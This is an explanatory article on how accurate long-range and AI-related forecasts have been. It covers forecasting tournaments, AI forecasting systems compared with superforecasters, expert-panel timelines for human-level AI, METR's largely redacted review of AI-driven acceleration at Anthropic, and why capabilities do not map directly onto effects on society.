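The Brier score barely separates the two forecasters, while the logarithmic score separates them clearly. But it still needs the epidemic to happen first.

The specialists put the chance of nuclear war at 29% within 50 years and 40% within a century. The other forecasters almost agreed, at 30% and 42%, so the specialists' better record on shorter-range forecasts gives no reason to raise or lower the longer-range estimates.

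Tetlock and colleagues also tried to project accuracy beyond 25 years by fitting curves to the three horizons they had. The curves suggest that border forecasts become no better than saying 50% every time shortly after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a century. Three points are very few for fitting a curve, and a sudden run of wars or secessions would make the projection wrong.

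### A one-year test during a pandemic

Social scientists have had less success forecasting over one year than Tetlock's participants had over 25 years. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative invited teams of researchers to predict 12 monthly measures of American society. These covered life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and bias about Asian Americans, about African Americans, and about women and careers.

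In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the year from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams received data up to September 2020 and forecast the last six months of that period. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with three simple models: the historical average, a straight trend line and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen before. For the first tournament, they also asked 802 members of the public to make the same forecasts.

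On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the public or the simple models. In the first tournament, they beat all three models on only one of 12 measures, which was openly stated bias about women and careers. They beat the public on four measures. In the second tournament, they beat all three models on five measures, but a straight trend line predicted polarisation much better than they did. Even compared with the five best forecasts for each measure, a trend line would have had a smaller error about half the time.

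About 40% of the forecasts relied only on theory or intuition, and these were less accurate than forecasts that used past data. Simpler statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams also did better when they included people from several disciplines, people who had published research on the subject or people who had entered forecasting tournaments before. Teams that felt sure of their forecasts were no more accurate than teams that didn't. Each of these advantages was small, and most of the differences in accuracy that the analysis could explain depended on what was being forecast.

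The pandemic made this an unusual test. The organisers chose measures that existing theories linked to disease or isolation, so the theories had a fair chance of helping, but 2020 still included shocks unlike anything in the data. A team that forecast badly that year might do well in a calmer one.

In the first tournament, forecasts were more accurate for the second six months than for the first six. To compare measures, the organisers divided each error by the average error of a "same as last month" guess on the past data. This ratio averaged 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the next six. Many measures had jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back towards normal. Teams that had mostly projected recent values forward missed the jump but were closer to the truth once it had faded.

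Teams that entered both tournaments cut their average error in forecasting the same six months from 2.54 to 1.99 after seeing data from the start of the pandemic. But teams that revised an old forecast did no better than teams starting fresh, so the new data probably mattered more than feedback on past mistakes.

The two studies suggest that how far ahead a forecast looks is only part of what makes it difficult. A slow process with a few known causes can be easier to forecast over 25 years than public opinion that has just been disrupted is over six months.

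### Why old predictions are so hard to score

Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be because Open Philanthropy bases some of its grants on what may happen decades ahead. People have made such forecasts for centuries. He found collections of forecasts for ten years or more and commissioned a new study of them, but concluded that they revealed little about their accuracy.

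The most common problem is vague wording. In 1964 forecasters expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000. Whether that came true depends on whether it meant one vaccine against everything or wide use of several ordinary ones. Another forecast from that year expected wide access to a central data store some time between 1971 and 1991. That forecast came true if a few thousand users count as wide access, but it was far too early if wide access requires a billion.

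Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Checking it requires deciding where each city ends and finding population figures for the right year.

Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Leaving the number out can have serious consequences. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

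Even with clear wording and good data, a poor scoring method can mark a reasonable forecast as wrong. The study that Open Philanthropy commissioned treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described which antennas would make up a spacecraft communication network in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the network had already looked like that in 1972. A 1978 forecast said 55.2% of Canadian women would be in work in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast as a failure because the share had passed 55% five years early.

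Two other problems make it hard to tell skill from luck. Few old studies recorded what a simple trend line or an ordinary member of the public would have predicted, so nobody knows how difficult the questions were. And few forecasters expected anyone to check their forecasts, so they had little reason to care about being right. Muehlhauser found no large and varied set of forecasts looking ten or more years ahead that avoided all these problems. The 25-year forecasts from Tetlock's project, which came due later, fill only a small part of that gap.

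### Have AI forecasters caught up?

An AI system can answer thousands of questions in the time a person needs for one, so it could produce a track record much faster. Such systems are usually compared with superforecasters, who have mostly shown their skill over short periods. In the project that identified them, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at picking the more likely answer, while superforecasters were clearly better than chance and roughly as accurate as they were four months ahead.

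ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. One type of question comes from public statistics, such as share prices or counts of violent events. The other comes from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet money or reputation on future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

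The best of these AI systems, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for recent news. Several models then make forecasts, and another model evaluates their reasoning and produces the final number. On market questions, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before.

The entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, which is consistent with equal skill but also with a modest human lead that the contest had too few questions to detect. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figures were 14% to 16%.

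*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's response to the announcement, objected that the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with an old score on different questions. Statistical adjustments are used to account for these differences, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that they grow less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment added that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a stake in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' work, but its criticisms of the comparison are fair.

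Others think the comparison favours humans. A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post pointed out that the comparison is between one AI system and the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so an AI system that matches it may be better than a typical superforecaster.

The market questions raise a different difficulty because forecasters can see the current market price when they answer. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, which is close to copying. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the results of 527 forecasters in August. Of those with enough finished questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none reliably beat it. A Cassi entry and the superforecasters' median came closest. Equal scores on these questions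 may therefore show mainly that both forecasters stayed close to a good price.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. The newspaper's AI system did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices, while Good Judgment's superforecasters had done better. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, compared with a little over 90% in the market. They were right, but one correct forecast doesn't show that their certainty was justified.

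### A fresh comparison

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids several of these problems by bringing in human forecasters each time. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports on a contest from early 2026 in which ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other.

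For a yes-or-no question, the contest compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the answer that turned out to be right:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right)$$

Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals had given the right answer a 50% probability, bots scoring −20 would have given it about 41%, and bots scoring −1.25 would have given it 49.4%.

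| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The best individual forecasters are still human. Professionals took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

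All 274 summer bots together scored −12.08, far below the best ten. Averaging works when forecasters have some skill and make different mistakes, as Tetlock's participants did, but adding many weak forecasters can make a good group less accurate.

People who follow the field have changed their minds quickly. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, used to argue that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, arguing that language models equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. The Metaculus results support rough equality more than an AI lead, but the human advantage on questions a few months ahead has almost disappeared.

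### Do the machines see any further?

All of this evidence is about the near future. Metaculus's spring questions concerned events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or what petrol would cost in April. On ForecastBench, a system can enter the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. The leading Cassi entry is dated 10 May 2026, so the questions behind its July ranking had probably run for less than three months. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted earlier in the year that the questions resolved by then tended to cover short periods and subjects with plenty of data, and that longer-term questions were still unresolved.

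Speed doesn't solve this problem, since nobody can score a forecast about 2051 until 2051. Testing AI systems on old questions is risky, because the internet text used to train them includes the outcomes. A model asked in 2026 whether North Korea would build a bomb after 1997 would be reproducing the answer from its training data. Developers could train a model only on text from before 1997, but it would have much less training data than today's best systems, so its results might not apply to them.

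Search can also leak answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system matched expert forecasters on ForecastBench, but the comparison used questions whose answers were already known. Its developers tried to keep later information out but found that a small share of the search results still contained it.

A government usually wants to know what would happen if it banned or paid for something, as well as what will happen. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems have probably improved since, but the experts Alexander spoke to still thought them weaker than top superforecasters.

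Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose a recession makes voters throw out a government, and the recession then continues. A forecaster could correctly predict a weak economy if the opposition wins, even though the opposition's victory did not weaken the economy. To judge whether the victory has any effect, the forecaster has to consider what else differs between a future where the opposition wins and one where it loses. An AI system could work through a thousand combinations of circumstances, more than any human team would have time for, but no study has yet shown how well this works.

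The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to test it with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how often each outcome follows and what the decision caused. Tetlock and colleagues had recommended simulations because they allow repeated runs, which history doesn't. But the game's rules are fixed, and players can't invent a technology that its designers left out.

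## How well have AI's progress and effects been forecast?

Early AI researchers expected much faster progress than they got. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. A date 20 years away is near enough to interest an audience but far enough off that few people will remember to check it. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' dates looked no different from other people's, but Katja Grace,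 who surveys AI researchers, later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed.

In the past few years, forecasters have answered clearer questions about nearer dates and attached probabilities to their answers. Most of their large errors about what AI can do have been in the opposite direction from those in earlier forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict AI's scores on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that progress was much faster than the forecasters expected. Forecasters in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023 also underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

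A bigger test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

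| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results weren't independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably miss all four, so the record looks more like one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

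The gold medal also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five of the six problems, and that none of the five was harder than problems AI could already solve. A harder set of problems might have delayed the medal by a year. This does little to excuse the 2022 forecasts, though, because it means AI could solve problems as hard as those five before July 2025.

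The participants weren't generally pessimistic about technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than simple rules which assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Such rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were about these. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than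 assuming that trends would continue.

The institute also examined whether the more accurate short-range forecasters mostly held one view of the long-range risks, since that would have been some reason to trust that view. In 2022 the median expert had given a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

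This is weak evidence that no link exists. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the groups differed so little in accuracy that chance could easily hide a modest link. A person can also make a good guess about a mathematics benchmark without having any opinion on whether people could control a much more capable system. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

### Forecasts for 2025

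In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, forecasters made predictions only about a year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
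| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

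The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Some people who guessed too low on Cybench thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, so their forecasts were about corporate behaviour as well as technology.

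Forecasts of AI's effects were worse than forecasts of its progress. Respondents underestimated AI revenue, partly because the starting figure was out of date. But even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the doubling or tripling that many respondents assumed would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

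They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI attributes the miss mainly to doubts that AI could help non-experts. However, the rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that AI did not clearly increase how many beginners completed the central tasks. A forecaster with those doubts could therefore have predicted the trial's result correctly despite misjudging the rating.

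People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than people who expected it later. As in the tournament, short-range accuracy gave no reason to prefer either side's long-range forecasts. Some people doubt that human-level AI is near because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Other doubters expect rapid progress but think benchmarks have little to do with most jobs, so a year of benchmark scores can't be evidence against their view.

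### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and company staff every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported the first forecasts from the panel's 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven important open questions in mathematics in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time the forecasts were published.

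AI solved another within ten months. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that proof.

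A 60% forecast isn't wrong when the event happens. The surprise was the timing. If the median expert had thought a solution equally likely in each of the 15 years, as long as none had come yet, 60% by 2040 would imply about 6% in the first:

$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 0.06$$

Anyone who expected AI to keep improving should have put even less probability on the first year and more on the later ones. The panel was also divided. A quarter of the experts gave the problem more than an 81% chance of being solved by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Across the questions that let experts state their uncertainty, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

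AI overtook forecasts of programming ability even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that included the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. That was only five problems out of 15, and a reader noted that earlier models had together solved three of them.

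Most of the panel's forecasts about society are for dates still in the future. In 2025, for example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

The panel answered a further round between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before AI solved the Millennium problems. One question used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, as a technology of the decade, and electricity is at level 8, as a technology of the century. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For AI's impact by 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these average probabilities:

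| Level | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Both groups therefore thought AI would more likely than not matter at least as much as electricity. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed.

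The panel also forecast when human-level AI would arrive. This meant an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happened, the median expert's middle estimate for the date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

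The condition is easy to lose when people repeat the date. An 80% chance that it happens at all, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if so, together give a 40% chance by 2050. By the same reckoning there is a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. (These sums combine medians from separate answers, so they are approximate.)

One forecast in the same survey nearly came true before the survey was over. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected this figure to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

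### How wording moves the answer

Forecasts of human-level AI can differ by decades depending on the question asked, even within one survey. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. The median date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

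The forecasts for tasks and occupations are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology. But respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. A more likely explanation is that "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons, plumbers and priests, while "every task" makes them think of things computers are already getting better at.

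Forecasts of when AI will arrive can also depend on how the question is framed. Someone can ask for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives by a certain year. Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of AI stays the same.

The answers also change a lot between surveys. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 for every task and 2164 for full automation. They moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year, so neither date deserves much trust. The direction may still be informative, since Sarma and colleagues find that prediction markets and models of computing power have also moved towards earlier dates. But all of these forecasters follow the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked from separate information.

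### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*. In this scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The group has since moved its forecast dates both earlier and later.

| When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that outperforms the best programmers, in the scenario | March 2027 |
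| About the start of 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 (all the group's forecasters) |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from a scenario, which describes one possible future and not necessarily the one its writers think most likely. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the change between the second and third rows, and a similar change in the forecast of Eli Lifland, another forecaster.

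Until the summer, the group's model relied on METR's measurements of task length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has a serious weakness because nobody knows how long a task AI must manage before it can replace programmers. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Their dates became only slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

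Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They gave a 35 to 65% chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. The biggest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI's own contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026.

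A surprise of this size is evidence against the model, although unlikely things do happen. Suppose someone had thought this model and a rival equally likely to be right, and the rival had given the speed-up a 40% chance. That is ten times the chance this model gave it, so the odds should now be ten to one in the rival's favour.

Lifland and colleagues tried several replacements. Extrapolating the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The group also kept its old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That last method relies on the part of the model that events had just cast doubt on, since the remaining futures were extreme outcomes in the original model. The methods don't independently confirm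 one another, because most of them draw on METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal figures.

The group argues for a pause in frontier AI development, and its forecasts support that case. But it had previously moved its predicted dates later, which suggests that it didn't choose them only to cause alarm.

Differences in wording don't fully explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the expert panel's. Both describe AI that outperforms professionals at non-physical work. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give it roughly even odds before 2028, while the median panellist's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered before METR published, which may explain some of the gap, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree this much.

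### What outsiders cannot see

METR assessed Anthropic's rate of progress using information that most forecasters will never have. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees, though METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

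The public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. In the main analysis, Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

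METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the full version either.

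Commercial secrecy and safety are hard to separate here. If the missing pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them would help outsiders forecast progress but also help rivals accelerate it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows that released models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models included. A careful outsider who saw only released models could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion in October despite sound reasoning. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

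Insiders' claims only partly solve the problem of forecasting AI progress. Mowshowitz argues that people at AI companies were saying loudly that progress was accelerating, and that everyone else should have listened. But those people also had products and shares to sell, and outsiders had no good way to tell sincere warnings from advertising.

Anthropic's public statements were also more definite than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's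 Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has special provisions that apply if the company observes or expects AI-driven progress at twice the old pace. Cotra, who had to judge from outside the company, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing to investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

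Private figures can also mislead people who do get to see them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That sounds incompatible with models improving only twice as fast, but Cotra shows how both could be true. Suppose better software and more computing power had each supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace. To double the total, software has to improve three times as fast:

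$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2$$

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, and computing power doesn't speed up, then tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, because the rate grows with the square root of labour. Cotra's full range at this stage is four to nine. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the staff's 12, but the polls were loose and the calculation depends on assumptions that nobody has tested well.

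Outsiders know little about unreleased models, which affects some forecasts of malign use more than others. Most fraudsters and hackers can't use those models either, so released and open-weight models are a reasonable guide to what these people can do in the next few months. Public releases are a worse guide to capture, because the insiders best placed to misuse a model would learn what it can do before a forecaster who follows only public releases.

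## Why does knowing what AI can do not tell us how society will change?

Even a forecaster with full access to a developer's unreleased models would know only what those models can do. Their effect on society also depends on diffusion, the process by which people and institutions make a technology part of what they routinely do. Most of the people who decide how that happens, such as hospital managers, judges and voters, don't work for AI companies.

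### From a capability to its effects

An AI system that can draft a sound commercial contract won't change legal work until law firms adopt it, which means paying for it, trusting it and connecting it to their files. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

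Adopting AI may change little on its own. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts faster but a senior lawyer still reads every one as slowly as before, more contracts just wait for review. To gain more, the firm has to reorganise, perhaps by letting junior staff approve routine contracts.

The law also limits what the firm can do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on AI-enabled legal advice. Legal limits can appear quickly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled them for every customer within hours. The models were just as capable as before, but nobody outside the company could use them.

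Prices then affect how many lawyers the firm needs. Suppose 100 lawyers write 1,000 contracts a month, AI doubles what each can write, and competition brings the price down. If clients now order 1,500 contracts, the firm needs only 75 lawyers. If low prices attract small businesses that had never used a lawyer, and orders reach 2,500, it needs 125. The AI is equally good in both cases, so a forecaster couldn't learn which to expect by testing it more thoroughly.

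Public reaction can also slow a technology or change how people use it. Kapoor and colleagues point to resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Researchers showed early on that decision-making algorithms could discriminate against minorities. An essay on the ethics of future technology from the Knight First Amendment Institute credits their criticism with keeping the actual harm below what readers of their work might have feared.

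These steps also affect one another. An outcry over lost jobs could lead to a law that makes AI more expensive to use and slows its adoption. A forecaster therefore can't always work through the steps just once, in order.

### Electric motors and hypertext

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920.

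In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shafts. Many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts, which saved some energy but left the work unchanged.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But these changes often required a new factory, and owners had little reason to build one while the old one still made money. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design such factories, and power had to become cheaper. Manufacturing productivity finally surged in the 1920s.

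An engineer in 1890 could have understood electric motors perfectly without knowing when they would change factory work. That depended on how soon old factories wore out and how quickly managers learned to reorganise work around the motors. AI may spread faster because it reaches people through computers and phones they already own, whereas electricity needed new power stations and wiring. But AI also requires people to reorganise work.

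Forecasters can also be too cautious about a technology they understand well. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* quotes a 1991 paper on hypertext, which is text that links to other documents. The paper favoured hypertext and judged that the technology for a prototype already existed, but it expected that hypertext would struggle to attract as many readers as serious books. Ten years later, about half a billion people were online, and most of them were reading hypertext on the web.

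Later writers made the opposite mistake about the internet. As the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts, some predicted that it would trap people in "filter bubbles" where they saw only opinions they already held. Others feared that targeted advertising would let companies control people. The effects of filtering proved much more complicated, and research has found that targeted advertising has modest effects at most. Critics of targeted advertising had relied too heavily on the claims of the companies that sold it.

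### How errors build up

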